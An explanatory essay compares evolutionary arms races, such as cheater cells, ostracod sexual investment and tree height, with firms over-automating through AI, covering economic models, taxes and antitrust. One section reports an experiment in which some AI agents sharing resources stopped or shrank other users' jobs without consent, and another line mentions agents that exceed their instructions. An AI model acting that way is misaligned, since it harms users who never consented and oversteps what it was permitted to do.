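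If cheaters start as 10% of the cells and are twice as likely as cooperators to become spores, they make up 47% of the population after three rounds and 88% after six. They keep their advantage in each round even as the total number of spores falls. Unlike trees competing for light, cheaters destroy something the group has to make for itself.

However, the experiments may exaggerate the danger from cheaters in soil. The two cheater strains that Schaal and colleagues used came from populations that had spent 1,000 generations in a nutrient-rich liquid, where they had no need to form spores. The researchers grew each strain with either plenty of nutrients or a tenth as much, then mixed one cheater with every nine cooperators. Cheating generally brought a smaller advantage, or none, when either the cheaters or the cooperators had grown with few nutrients. Food in soil is often scarce, which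 may help cooperation survive there.

Collapse also happens outside the laboratory. Some Cape honey bee workers stop helping their colony and lay their own eggs. This leaves too few bees doing the work, and the colony collapses. But this selfishness destroys a colony rather than the species.

### Ostracods and beetles

Races for mates can also be dangerous, and fossils provide some of the best evidence. Ostracods are tiny crustaceans with a hinged shell. In one large group, males have longer shells than females to make room for the organs that pump sperm. Palaeontologists can therefore tell the sexes apart and estimate how much the males of an extinct species invested in competing to father offspring.

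In *High male sexual investment as a driver of extinction in fossil ostracods* (2018), Martins, Puckett and colleagues traced 93 species through rocks in Mississippi that formed between about 84 and 66 million years ago. Because a species can be alive but missing from a layer of rock, they used a method that ecologists apply to marked animals, which allows for individuals that a search misses. The estimated extinction rate was 0.64 per million years for species with the highest male investment and 0.06 for those with the lowest. At those rates, a species' chance of dying out within a million years is 47% with the highest investment and 6% with the lowest.

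Martins and colleagues still found the link after accounting for how widespread each species was and which family it belonged to, and found similar results with fossils from Alabama. But shell shape is only an indirect measure of male investment. These males also probably competed through their sperm rather than by fighting, so the result may not apply to antlers.

Studies of living species in the wild have mostly found either that extinction risk is higher where competition for mates is stronger, or that competition has no effect. One linked larger horns to a higher risk among antelopes, cattle and their relatives. Because the species are still alive, these studies have to rely on signs such as shrinking populations or conservation status.

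Experiments with flour beetles suggest the opposite. In *Sexual selection protects against extinction* (2015), Lumley, Michalczyk and colleagues kept beetles for many generations under strong or weak competition for mates. According to The Molecular Ecologist's *Sexual selection and population fitness* (2015), they changed the ratio of males to females in one set of populations, while in another set females mated with either one male or several. They then mated brothers with sisters for generations, which exposes harmful mutations.

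Some families with a history of strong competition survived 20 generations of inbreeding. All those with a history of weak competition or none were extinct after ten. Lumley and colleagues concluded that competition had removed harmful mutations.

Selection among males can remove such mutations with little harm to the population, because females can still lay as many eggs as before. Suppose a harmful gene variant makes up 10% of the copies in each sex, and males that carry it father half as many offspring as other males. The variant then makes up only about 5% of the copies fathers pass on but still 10% of those mothers pass on, so its frequency falls to just under 8% in one generation.

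In 2019 Justin Cally, Devi Stuart-Fox and Luke Holman combined 459 results from 65 experiments that varied the strength of competition for mates. On average, competition between males improved traits related to survival and reproduction, especially in females and in stressful conditions. The effect was weaker on direct measures such as extinction, so the beetles may be an unusually favourable case.

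The fossil and beetle results are compatible because the studies compared different amounts of competition under different threats. The beetle experiment compared strong competition with little or none, in laboratory populations that didn't have to find food or escape predators and whose main threat was harmful mutations. The ostracods had evolved in the wild, and the largest difference was between the species at the extremes. A male's enormous sperm pump uses resources that could have helped him survive when conditions changed, and if a few males father most of the young, the population loses genetic variety. Moderate competition might therefore protect a population while intense competition endangers it.

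The evidence from ostracods only partly supports this idea. Martins, Hunt and colleagues (2020) found in *Shifts In Sexual Dimorphism Across a Mass Extinction In Ostracods* that groups with very high and very low male investment both declined across the mass extinction 66 million years ago. But before the extinction, the species with the lowest investment had lasted longest.

It also matters whether the trait harms females, since the number of young depends mainly on them. Selection can spread a trait that helps males to mate even if the same genes harm females, but it then favours other genes that switch the trait off in females. In the model from *Directional and disruptive selection in populations structured by class and continuous ontogeny*, populations go extinct at lower levels of female mortality if the sexes can't evolve different growth rates. Most female deer don't grow antlers,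 which probably makes antlers less dangerous to the species than to the males that carry them.

### Where the gains run out

Many races, including the one for tree height, stop where further escalation no longer benefits the individual. *Evolutionary Branching under Asymmetric Competition* (Kisdi, 1999) shows that the important quantity is the loss as a proportion of the individual's growth rate.

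Suppose plants could grow up to ten metres tall, and each metre used a tenth of the resources that a stemless plant could put into seeds. The first metre would reduce seed production by 10%, but growing from eight metres to nine would halve it. If overtopping the neighbours by a metre were worth about a quarter of the seeds a plant was already producing, the race would stop at about six metres. The plants would then produce 40% as many seeds as they would without stems, which is a heavy loss but not a collapse.

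This works only if the proportional loss becomes large enough before the population reaches a dangerous threshold. In the example based on Matsuda and Abrams's model, each step reduced numbers by the same 10%, so the race never stopped. Further gains can also become less useful, as when an animal's territory grows so large that it can't travel fast enough to gather all the food in it.

A shrinking population can also slow a race, if competing brings less benefit when rivals are scarce. Some bacteria release toxins that kill others of their own species, but produce less toxin when few other bacteria are around. To prevent extinction, that restraint has to begin before the population becomes too small to recover.

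A race can even reverse. Kisdi describes models in which much smaller mutants invade a population of large animals. They lose every contest, but they save so much by staying small that they can live alongside the larger animals or replace them, after which the race starts again. This happens only if the mutants are much smaller and enough resources are left over for them. Staying small would fail in the two-tree game, because a short tree beside a tall one gets no light.

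### Relatives and closed communities

Restraint can spread among relatives because they share genes. But Rankin, Bargum and Kokko point out that this requires the relatives to compete for resources with the wider population, and wild plants growing next to their relatives mostly don't.

The social amoeba *Dictyostelium discoideum* also gathers to form spores when it starves. In the wild, cells in a group are so closely related that cheaters capable of destroying cooperation should not be able to spread. A mutant cheater of this kind can do well in the laboratory when researchers mix unrelated cells.

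Keeping groups apart can have a similar effect. In 2006 Benjamin Kerr and colleagues grew bacteria and the viruses that infect them in small wells, and moved samples from well to well. A virus that reproduces without restraint outcompetes a restrained one in the same well, but soon kills the bacteria both depend on. The viruses evolved more restraint when they could move only to nearby wells than when they could move to any well.

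For this to work, greedy viruses must usually run out of bacteria before they can reach other wells. But some viruses must still move, or nothing would refill the empty wells. Dieckmann and Ferrière describe models in which too little movement drives the whole population extinct. If leaving home is dangerous, selection favours animals that stay, and eventually too few leave to replace local populations that die out.

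### Police

In many insect colonies, workers eat eggs laid by other workers, so a worker gains little by laying eggs instead of helping the colony. This kind of policing works only if others can detect the offence and punishing it takes so little effort that nobody gains much by leaving it to someone else.

When these conditions are not met, the conflict remains. Cape honey bee workers can lay eggs that escape policing, and *Melipona* colonies cannot stop too many females from becoming queens.

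Bacteria can police one another without a nervous system. *The Limits of Our Explanation* describes an experiment in which *Myxococcus* cooperators lived with cheaters for a long time and evolved a way to suppress them, probably by releasing an inhibiting substance. *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* produces cyanide, which cooperating cells can break down but cheaters cannot, because they lack the enzyme. The cooperators don't need to detect cheaters, since the poison harms only cells that cheat.

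### Selection among species

Extinction can remove some of the species that waste most on competition among their own members. *Approaches to Macroevolution* gives possible examples of traits that spread within species but make extinction more likely, including large bodies in mammals and self-fertilisation in plants.

A rival species can make such a trait much more dangerous. In *Species-level selection reduces selfishness through competitive exclusion*, Rankin, López-Sepulcre and colleagues (2007) modelled two species that use many of the same resources. In one example, selection leads members of one species to put about 9% of their effort into fighting each other. Its population falls only slightly when it lives alone, but it goes extinct when it shares the resources with a species that doesn't fight.

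They also simulated many species that differed in how much their members could gain by fighting. When each species lived alone, extinctions roughly halved the gain from fighting in the typical surviving species. When species competed with one another, it halved again. So species in which fighting brought large gains tended to disappear, even though selection within each species still favoured fighting.

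Selection among species requires that species differ in how strongly their members gain from selfishness, and that they go extinct often enough to matter. The wasteful trait must also make a species worse at competing with others. Fighting over nests can do that, but height helps a species compete, because a tall tree shades shorter species as well as its own. Selection among species may therefore do little to shorten forests, even though all the trees in them use wood to compete.

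### Ornaments that disappear

Evolutionary trees show that animals often lose the traits they use to win mates. In 2001 the biologist John Wiens reviewed such trees and found many cases in which males had lost their ancestors' bright colours or other ornaments. Male mallards have glossy green heads, for example, but the males of some closely related ducks on remote islands look much like the females.

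An ornament can disappear when females stop preferring it, when it attracts more predators, or when males have fewer rivals. It may also disappear by chance. For selection to remove it, the ornament must harm the individual male more than it helps him, and some males must inherit a smaller one. The loss doesn't have to benefit the species, and the race can resume if females start preferring the ornament again.

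## Whether delegating to AI costs every firm

Delegating to AI can leave every firm worse off only if it causes a loss larger than the saving on wages. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, the loss comes from layoffs, which leave customers with less to spend.

### Fewer workers, fewer customers

The model describes an industry of identical firms. Each firm chooses what share of its tasks to automate, and each automated task puts one person out of work.

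| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *s* | the saving on an automated task, which is the wage minus the price of the AI | 0.70 |
| ℓ | the spending that the industry loses for each automated task | 0.35 |
| *k* | friction, or how quickly tasks become harder to automate | 1 |
| *N* | the number of firms | 7 |

The example uses one of the paper's sets of values. The wage for a task is 1, and AI does it for 0.30. Workers who lose their jobs replace 30% of their lost pay through new jobs or benefits, so each is 0.70 worse off. Workers spend half of their income on the industry's products, so the industry loses half of that 0.70, or 0.35.

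Let α be the share of tasks that one firm automates and ᾱ the average share across all the firms. Compared with a world in which nobody automates, the firm's profit per task changes by

*s*α − ℓᾱ − (*k*/2)α²

The last term represents the work of fitting AI into the business. It grows with the square of α because firms automate the easiest tasks first.

The seven firms split the industry's sales equally. When one of them automates a task, the industry loses 0.35, but that firm loses only a seventh of it, or 0.05. It therefore automates until α = (*s* − ℓ/*N*)/*k*, which is 65% of its tasks. If the firms decided jointly, they would count the whole 0.35 and stop at (*s* − ℓ)/*k*, or 35%. The difference is the over-automation gap:

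ℓ(1 − 1/*N*)/*k*

A firm with no rivals has no gap, because it bears the entire loss of sales itself. The gap grows with competition: it is 30 percentage points with seven firms and approaches 35 with very many.

The next table shows what happens when every firm automates the same share, with each firm's original wage bill set at 100.

| Share of tasks automated | 0% | 35% | 65% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
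| **Who would choose it** | | firms deciding jointly | seven firms deciding alone | very many firms deciding alone |
| **Saving on wages, after paying for AI** | 0 | 24.5 | 45.5 | 49.0 |
| **Cost of fitting AI in** | 0 | 6.1 | 21.1 | 24.5 |
| **Lost sales** | 0 | 12.3 | 22.8 | 24.5 |
| **Change in profit** | 0 | +6.1 | +1.6 | 0 |

Because each decides alone, the seven firms give up almost three-quarters of the profit they could have gained from AI. With very many firms, each earns exactly what it would have earned without AI.

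That is still milder than the two-tree game, in which both trees end up with less than they had when they were short. The firms do worse than they did before AI only if the saving *s* is smaller than ℓ(2 − 1/*N*), which is 0.65 for seven firms. If AI saved 0.60 per task, for example, each firm would automate 55% of its tasks and end up 1.4 units worse off than if nobody had automated. The loss would be largest, at 4.5 units, if AI saved 0.35 per task, the same amount the industry loses in sales. If AI saved less than 0.05, no firm would automate.

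### Automating whatever rivals do

If six firms automate 35% and the seventh automates 65%, the seventh gains 10.6 units instead of the 6.1 it would gain at 35%. If the other six automate 65% and the seventh stays at 35%, it loses 2.9 units, whereas it would gain 1.6 by matching them. In both cases, automating 65% rather than 35% leaves the seventh firm 4.5 units better off.

In the basic model, firms don't automate in response to their rivals. Each would automate 65% of its tasks even if none of the others used AI. Although Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas call this an arms race, the firms are more like Hardin's herders, who add cows because each bears only part of the damage to the pasture. They are less like trees, because a tree without neighbours gains little from a trunk, while a firm alone in its market would still automate 35% of its tasks.

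The harm also reaches rivals differently. A tall tree takes light directly from the tree next to it. In the model, a firm that automates harms its rivals only indirectly, because some of the people it lays off used to be their customers.

### When better AI gains nobody a customer

Competition for customers matters when AI produces more than the worker it replaces. Suppose seven firms each make 100 units and split the customers' spending in proportion to output. If one firm raises its output to 120, its share of sales rises from 14.3% to 16.7%. Once all seven make 120, each firm's share is 14.3% again. Customers spend no more in total than before, so the price falls by a sixth and each firm earns the same revenue as it did at the start.

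Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas call this a Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay where she is. Better AI gives each firm another reason to automate, but it doesn't change the share that would be best for all of them, so the gap between that share and the share they automate widens.

The effect can be large. Suppose customers from outside the industry spend ten times one firm's original wage bill on its products, and AI produces 20% more per task than a worker does. The seven firms would then automate about 89% of their tasks instead of 65%, and each would end up about 8 units worse off than if nobody had automated. This version is much closer to the forest, because each firm spends resources on an advantage that the other firms' spending cancels out.

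Customers, however, get a fifth more for their money. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that their totals, which add up profits and wages in money, understate this benefit. When every firm in an industry becomes more productive, there are more goods, even if the firms are no richer, whereas a taller forest gets no more light. Frank's hawks, which all became better hunters, are therefore a closer match for these firms than his elk.

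### If the people laid off find better jobs

The over-automation gap can also reverse, so that firms delegate too little. Suppose displaced workers move to jobs that pay 20% more than their old ones. Each automated task then adds 0.10 to the industry's sales instead of removing 0.35. The seven firms would do best by automating 80% of their tasks, but each would stop at about 71%, because most of the new spending would go to its rivals.

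Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say that building data centres and power supplies could create better-paid work. They think this is unlikely for now, because people who lost their jobs in earlier waves of displacement suffered large and lasting falls in earnings. But earnings may recover as people retrain and new occupations appear, so the same industry could automate too much for some years and too little later. A newer version of the abstract, quoted in full in Ganz's *Marx, Keynes, and A.I* (2026), limits the argument to a "transitioning economy".

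### Objections to the model

Ganz accepts the argument but thinks it only restates Marx's idea of coercive competition in modern terms. Other objections concern the assumptions.

One assumption in the model is that each automated task removes one worker. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) suggests that AI will take over many tasks within jobs but perhaps not the jobs themselves. An accountant who no longer checks receipts might spend the time advising clients. If the firm keeps paying that accountant, it loses no customer, but it doesn't save the wage either. Both *s* and ℓ shrink, but we can't tell from the model by how much.

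The assumption that workers spend half their income in their own industry is also doubtful. That share is far too high for most industries, since bank employees, for example, don't spend half their pay on banking. If the share were 5%, the seven firms would do best by automating 66.5% of their tasks and would choose 69.5%, a gap of only 3 percentage points. The high figure makes more sense for a whole economy, where firms in every industry lose customers because of layoffs in the others. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas similarly argue that a model of one industry understates the problem. On that reading, though, the harm comes mostly from firms in other markets, not from the rivals a firm is racing against.

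The lost sales also differ from a forest's extra wood, which uses real resources. In the basic model, each firm produces as much as before and sells all of it, so weaker demand lowers the price. With the outside spending from the earlier example, the price is about 12% lower when the seven firms automate 65% of their tasks. Anyone whose income has not fallen can buy the same goods for less. The model's closest match to the wood is the work of fitting AI in, which rises from 6.1 units to 21.1 as firms go from automating 35% of their tasks to 65%.

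In the model, price depends on how much customers spend, not on production costs, so firms keep whatever they save on wages. In many real markets, firms would undercut one another until customers got most of the savings. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas discuss price competition without modelling it formally, and expect the gap to remain. It probably would, because layoffs would still reduce spending. But firms that pass on their savings may be no richer than before, even if nothing was wasted.

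The model holds up better against two other objections. If owners spent half of their profits in the industry, they would replace some of the lost sales, but the seven firms would still automate 61% of their tasks. Wages could also fall as more people looked for work, which would make automation less attractive. But this would end the problem only if wages fell almost to the price of the AI, and workers who kept their jobs would then have little to spend.

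### Whether AI is replacing people yet

The mechanism requires layoffs large enough to reduce spending. Fortune (2026) reported in January that the forecasting firm Oxford Economics doubted that such layoffs were happening. If AI were replacing workers on a large scale, output per remaining worker should be growing faster, and in general it was not. According to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026), an analysis by Yale Budget Lab in October still found no clear link between AI use and employment.

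Managers have also expected more job losses than they have seen. *The state of AI in 2026*, by Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) for the consultancy McKinsey, reports a survey of 1,719 people in May and June. Among those whose organisations used AI, 14% said it had contributed to a smaller workforce over the past year, while 32% had expected it to in the 2025 survey. Now 39% expect it to over the coming year. Managers may be overestimating again, or the cuts may be late.

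These results don't refute the model, which describes what would happen if displacement outpaced new work. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say the effect may remain too small to detect if workers find new jobs quickly enough. They would count falling profits during mass layoffs as evidence, because a technology that lowers costs normally raises profits and the fall would be hard to explain otherwise. They expect the effect to be strongest in industries with many competing firms, and suggest looking at customer support, software services and the back offices of financial companies.

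### Wider use without wider profit

The survey by Tinkoff and colleagues shows part of the pattern that a Red Queen effect would produce. The share of organisations using AI at scale rose from 38% to 44% in a year, and 80% of respondents said AI had made them more productive. Yet only 37% said it had contributed anything to their organisation's operating profit, about the same as in 2025. The share reporting large benefits, with at least 5% of operating profit due to AI, stayed at about 6%.

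If rivals cancel out each other's gains, productivity can rise while profits stay flat, but flat profits can also have more ordinary causes. An employee who finishes a report an hour early may not produce anything else in that hour. A company may also need years to reorganise its work around a new technology. About three-quarters of the organisations reporting large benefits had fundamentally redesigned some of their work, compared with a quarter of the rest. This suggests that many firms gain little because they have done little to redesign their work, whatever their rivals are doing.

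The survey question is also a poor test of whether firms are in a race. A firm whose rivals have all adopted AI might answer that AI has added nothing to its profit, even though giving it up would be ruinous. Another might give the same answer because its software is useless. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to know what happens to a firm's profit and market share when its competitors adopt AI and it does not.

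Competitors also have not matched each other's use of AI so far. The share of organisations using AI agents at scale rose from 27% to 40% among those with annual revenue of at least $1 billion, but stayed at 22% among smaller ones. Gains from AI cancel out only when rivals catch up, so if large firms keep pulling ahead, they could profit for a long time at the expense of small ones, rather than every firm losing.

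### One agent each or one for everyone

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) reports a more direct experiment, on agents that share a resource. It compared teams of agents, one per user, with a single agent that served everyone. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers needed more computing than their shared overnight budget could provide, so the agents had to decide which jobs mattered most. In another, programmers competed to get their fixes into a piece of software before a deadline. In a third, urgent patients needed appointments at a clinic that was already full.

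The table shows results for two of Anthropic's models when the separate agents could message each other. The first two rows show the value of the completed work as a share of the best possible result. The third row shows how often an urgent patient got an appointment in time and the clinic also rebooked the patient who was moved to make room.

| | Opus 5, one agent for all | Opus 5, one agent each | Sonnet 5, one agent for all | Sonnet 5, one agent each |
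|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Computing budget** | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| **Software deadline** | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| **Clinic** | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In a fourth setting, agents arranged meals and trips for groups in which one member had a particular request. The single agent met that request about twice as often as the separate agents did.

This only superficially resembles the lower yield of soybeans that shared soil, because those soybeans grew too much root, while many of the agents did too little. As the number of teams sharing the computing budget grew from 4 to 16, the proportion of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. In the group bookings, agents often placed the order before reading the message containing the request.

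Some agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent. OpenAI's and Alibaba's models did this about four to seven times per run, Sonnet 5 about once every two runs, and Opus 5 never. But runs with such interference usually achieved more in total than runs without it, so the interference doesn't explain the teams' poor results.

Much of the loss was also easy to prevent. When Paliskara and colleagues told every clinic agent to book urgent patients the same day, act on information from relatives and finish the booking before ending the call, Opus 5's success rate rose from 71% to 95%, above the single agent's. The clinic agents mostly needed to do their jobs properly, unlike trees in a race for height, which can't escape it because each would lose by holding back.

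The experiment therefore supports the narrower worry that separate delegates can waste a shared resource even when nobody gains from the waste. It doesn't show that delegation itself causes the waste, because Paliskara and colleagues did not test people sharing the same budget or calendar. The agents also didn't work for rival firms, and their users could not win customers from one another.

### A price that keeps falling

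Each extra metre of height takes a tree more wood than the last. Similarly, the tasks a firm has yet to automate at any given moment are harder than the ones it has already automated. But the price of AI falls over time, whereas the physics of tree height doesn't change.

Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the price of reaching a given score on a benchmark, a standard test of AI ability, has been falling about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a 75% score on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. The price falls fastest when a level of ability is new, by about 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later.

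Suppose the price of AI in the seven-firm example falls 13-fold a year while wages and everything else stay the same.

| | Now | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Price of AI, as a share of the wage** | 30% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| **Best share to automate jointly** | 35% | 63% | 65% |
| **Share each firm chooses** | 65% | 93% | 95% |
| **Each firm's gain over no automation** | 1.6 | 15 | 17 |

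The stopping point moves a long way in the first year and hardly at all in the second, because AI that is almost free can't become much cheaper. After that, the difficulty of fitting AI into the business sets the limit. The over-automation gap stays at 30 percentage points throughout, but the firms are much better off than before AI. Cheaper AI therefore weakens the comparison with trees, even though it brings far more automation. AI that produces more per task has the opposite effect on firms, because each automates further to gain market share and the gains cancel out.

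Benchmark prices are only a rough guide to what a firm pays. Roodman (2026) bases the estimate in *The plunging price of thought* on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, not on business tasks such as payroll. Prices also fall at different rates on tests of the same subject. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites research in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and 3.23-fold on another.

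Firms also respond to lower prices by using more AI. Michael Chui of McKinsey says in the survey report that the use of tokens, the small units of text by which suppliers charge, has grown faster than the price per token has fallen. About one organisation in five says running costs have limited its use of AI, although 60% expect to invest more next year. Those bills would be comparable to the wood that trees grow to compete for height if firms were running ever more AI only to keep up with their rivals, but they are an ordinary business expense if they pay for work that customers value.

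### Who pays

The burden of delegation falls mostly on people other than the delegating firm's owners, whereas a tree bears the burden of its own trunk and a deer that of its own antlers. The table shows one automated task in the seven-firm example, with the worker's wage set at 100.

| | Effect of automating one task |
|---|---|
| **The firm that automates** | saves 70 and loses 5 in sales, before the cost of fitting AI in |
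| **Its six rivals** | lose 5 each in sales, or 30 in total |
| **The worker** | loses 100 in pay and recovers 30 |
| **The AI supplier** | receives 30 |
| **Customers as a group** | pay 35 less for the same goods |

If wages totalled 100 units before AI, automating 65% of tasks at every firm raises profits by 1.6 units and lowers workers' incomes by 45.5. Going back to 35% would raise profits by 4.5 units and workers' incomes by 21. Both firms and workers would gain, as Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas emphasise, but workers would gain almost five times as much.

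Even at the rate that is best for firms, workers lose 24.5 units and owners gain 6.1. If a dollar of workers' income counted for more than half as much as a dollar of profit, the best rate in this example would be zero. This calculation ignores what customers gain from lower prices, so it doesn't justify banning automation, but it does show that the loss firms impose on one another is a small part of what is at stake.

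Taxpayers may also pay, because the 30 units that the worker recovers can come from benefits as well as from a new job. More generous benefits would keep up spending and narrow the over-automation gap, but they would shift part of the burden from workers to taxpayers. The table also leaves out any damage done by agents that cheat or exceed their instructions. That damage can fall on people who have no dealings with the firm.

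How much workers lose depends on their bargaining power as well as the technology. The Economic Policy Institute's *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers* argues that slow wage growth comes from policy decisions that gave employers too much power and has little to do with AI. In the model, workers with more bargaining power could obtain severance pay for each automated task. Firms would then save less by automating, so they would automate less, and the workers they laid off would have more to spend.

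## Whether firms can hold back where trees cannot

Firms may be able to foresee a race and agree to hold back without being able to enforce the agreement. This weakens the usual objection to the comparison, which is that managers, unlike trees, can see a race coming, talk to their rivals and sign a contract, and that a government can punish anyone who breaks it.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas give the firms in their model perfect foresight. All seven firms in the earlier example know that each would gain more if they all stopped at automating 35% of their tasks, but they still automate 65%. Talking would not be enough to hold them to 35%, because every firm in the model gains by breaking its word. Talking is enough when people only need to settle on a common choice, such as which side of the road to drive on, because no driver gains by switching to the other side.

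### Agreements that firms can refuse to sign

Suppose courts enforce an agreement against the firms that sign it, but nobody can make a firm sign. If *M* of the *N* firms sign and maximise their joint profit, while the rest decide alone, each member automates a share of

(*s* − *M*ℓ/*N*)/*k*

Members consider the sales they cost one another but not those they cost outsiders, so larger groups hold back more. The table applies this formula to the seven firms and shows each firm's gain compared with a world where nobody automates.

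| Firms that sign | None | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Share each member automates** | | 55% | 50% | 40% | 35% |
| **Gain for each member** | | 2.1 | 2.8 | 4.8 | 6.1 |
| **Gain for each outsider** | 1.6 | 3.1 | 4.6 | 9.1 | |

The firms do best if all seven sign. But if one refuses, it gains 9.1 units instead of 6.1, because the other six are still holding back. Even in a group of four, a member would do slightly better by leaving. In a group of three, no member gains by leaving, but three firms that automate 55% of their tasks make little difference to the industry. Courts that enforce contracts are therefore not enough, because someone also has to make every firm take part.

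Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas give other reasons to expect such agreements to fail. Each firm does only a little harm to each of its rivals, so no two firms have much to bargain over. A firm can't easily check how much work its rivals have automated. Automation is also hard to undo, so retaliation doesn't reverse the damage.

This may be too pessimistic for industries with few firms, because the model has firms choose only once. Suppose the seven firms all hold at 35% year after year, and each will move to 65% for good as soon as it sees another do so. The first firm to move gains an extra 4.5 units in each year before its rivals notice and loses 4.5 in each year afterwards. If they notice after one year, it has lost overall by the end of the third. If they take five years, it stays ahead until the tenth. Large layoffs are hard to hide, and Block announced its own. A policy of not replacing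 people who leave is easier to hide. The arrangement would probably collapse if there were hundreds of competitors, or newcomers that never had staff to lay off.

### A tax on each automated task

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas favour a Pigouvian tax, named after the economist Arthur Pigou, which charges people for the harm they do to others. For each automated task, a firm would pay

ℓ(1 − 1/*N*)

which is the loss of sales that falls on its rivals. In the example this is 0.30, or 30% of the wage for the task. The saving on a task falls from 0.70 to 0.40, and each firm now finds it most profitable to stop at 35%, without having to trust the others.

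Other remedies don't change how much a firm chooses to automate. A 20% tax on profits takes the same share at every level of automation, so the most profitable level stays the same. A universal basic income gives customers more to spend, but it pays people the same amount whether or not they have lost their jobs, so a firm that automates another task still loses as many sales as it would without the payment.

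Whether firms would welcome the automation tax depends on what the government does with the money. Each firm would pay 10.5 units. If the government kept this, each firm would end up 4.4 units worse off than if nobody had automated, and worse off than in the untaxed race. If it returned the money in equal lump sums, each firm would gain the full 6.1. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think it more natural to spend the revenue on the people who lost their jobs, through wage insurance or retraining. As those people recovered more of their income, automation would do less harm and the tax could fall.

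The tax has several difficulties, most of which Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge. An authority would have to measure automation, perhaps from payrolls, purchasing records and audits. That is simple when software replaces a call centre, but much harder when an accountant supervises software that does half of their old job. The rate doesn't have to be exact. In the example, half the correct tax would reduce automation to 50% and, if the government returned the revenue, would recover three-quarters of the profit that the race destroys.

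Misjudging the labour market would be more serious. If laid-off workers soon found better jobs, firms would be automating too little, and the right policy would be a subsidy. If AI produced more than the workers it replaced, the basic rate would be too low to stop firms from automating to win market share. But a higher rate would also hold back technology that gives customers more for their money. A government would have to estimate all this while the price of AI was falling quickly.

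Firms could also move the work to a country without the tax. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest coordination between countries or a charge at the border, like those some governments have considered for carbon emissions.

### A regulator that moves first

A government that sets a tax acts first, and firms then adapt to it. Stein, Salvioli and colleagues (2023) study the same situation in biology in *Stackelberg evolutionary game theory*. The title refers to the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who analysed markets in which a leader moves before its followers. In the evolutionary version, the leader is a person, such as the manager of a fishery, and the followers are a population that adapts by natural selection.

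Heavy fishing favours fish that mature at a smaller size. Stein and colleagues compare two managers, both of whom know that fishing reduces the number of fish. The first treats the size of the fish as fixed and chooses the most profitable catch for that size. The fish evolve to be smaller, the manager adjusts the catch, and the result is intensive fishing, small fish and low profits. The second manager anticipates the evolution, fishes less and earns more from larger fish. This manager could make more money on any given day by fishing a little harder, so restraint is profitable only because it affects how the fish evolve.

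In another example, fishing gear works best on the most common type of fish. The fish don't change while fishing effort stays below about 0.45 on the model's scale, but above that they split into two types, both harder to catch and less able to get food. A manager who assumed the fish would stay the same would choose an effort of about 0.475, which is enough to split them. The best policy is to stop at 0.45. Similarly, in Stein and colleagues' model of cancer treatment, the highest dose a patient can tolerate leads to resistance and the disease progresses, while a lower dose keeps the tumour stable.

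AI regulators would also need to anticipate how firms adapt. Suppose a rule requires a person to approve every loan that software recommends. A bank might comply by paying one employee to click "approve" 300 times an hour. A regulator who expected this could limit approvals per hour, or slip in faulty applications to see whether the employee catches them.

This requires a lot of knowledge, and Stein and colleagues note that managers often can't monitor a population closely enough, don't know how fast it will evolve, and may not know which trait will change. Several managers with different aims can also interfere with one another, as governments might. Firms pose a further problem because they can lobby to change a rule before a government adopts it, whereas fish can adapt to a policy only after it is in place.

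### When restraint looks like a cartel

Firms that agree to hold back may also break the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". According to the legal publication Lawfare, courts treat price fixing and dividing up markets as illegal in themselves, but weigh the benefits of most other agreements against their harm to competition.

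An agreement to automate less could be hard to defend in court. In the version of the seven-firm example with outside spending, prices would be about 6% higher if the firms held automation at 35% than if they raced to 65%. A court would see seven rivals whose agreement raised both their prices and their profits, and it might give little weight to the jobs the agreement saved. A tax avoids this problem because the firms don't have to agree on anything.

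Antitrust law is already an obstacle for AI developers that want to slow down together. In June 2026, Felstead warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that it might prevent a coordinated pause. The rules have also become less clear. According to the American Action Forum, a policy institute, American agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and have asked for comments on a replacement. In September 2026, a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally agreeing to slow AI development (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI*, 2026).

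Officials disagree about what the companies should do. Lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged developers to coordinate (New York State Assembly, 2026). But when AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust law, the Trump administration called the request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026) called it "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. The companies may not need an exemption for everything they want to do. The lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the dispute suggests.

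### AI developers ask for a limit

These developers are racing to build more capable AI, not to delegate work to it. Their example is still useful evidence about whether competitors can recognise a race and ask for help slowing it.

On July 28, 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories that day, all from companies that build frontier models, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). The signatories wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" (quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, but did not ask for an immediate one.

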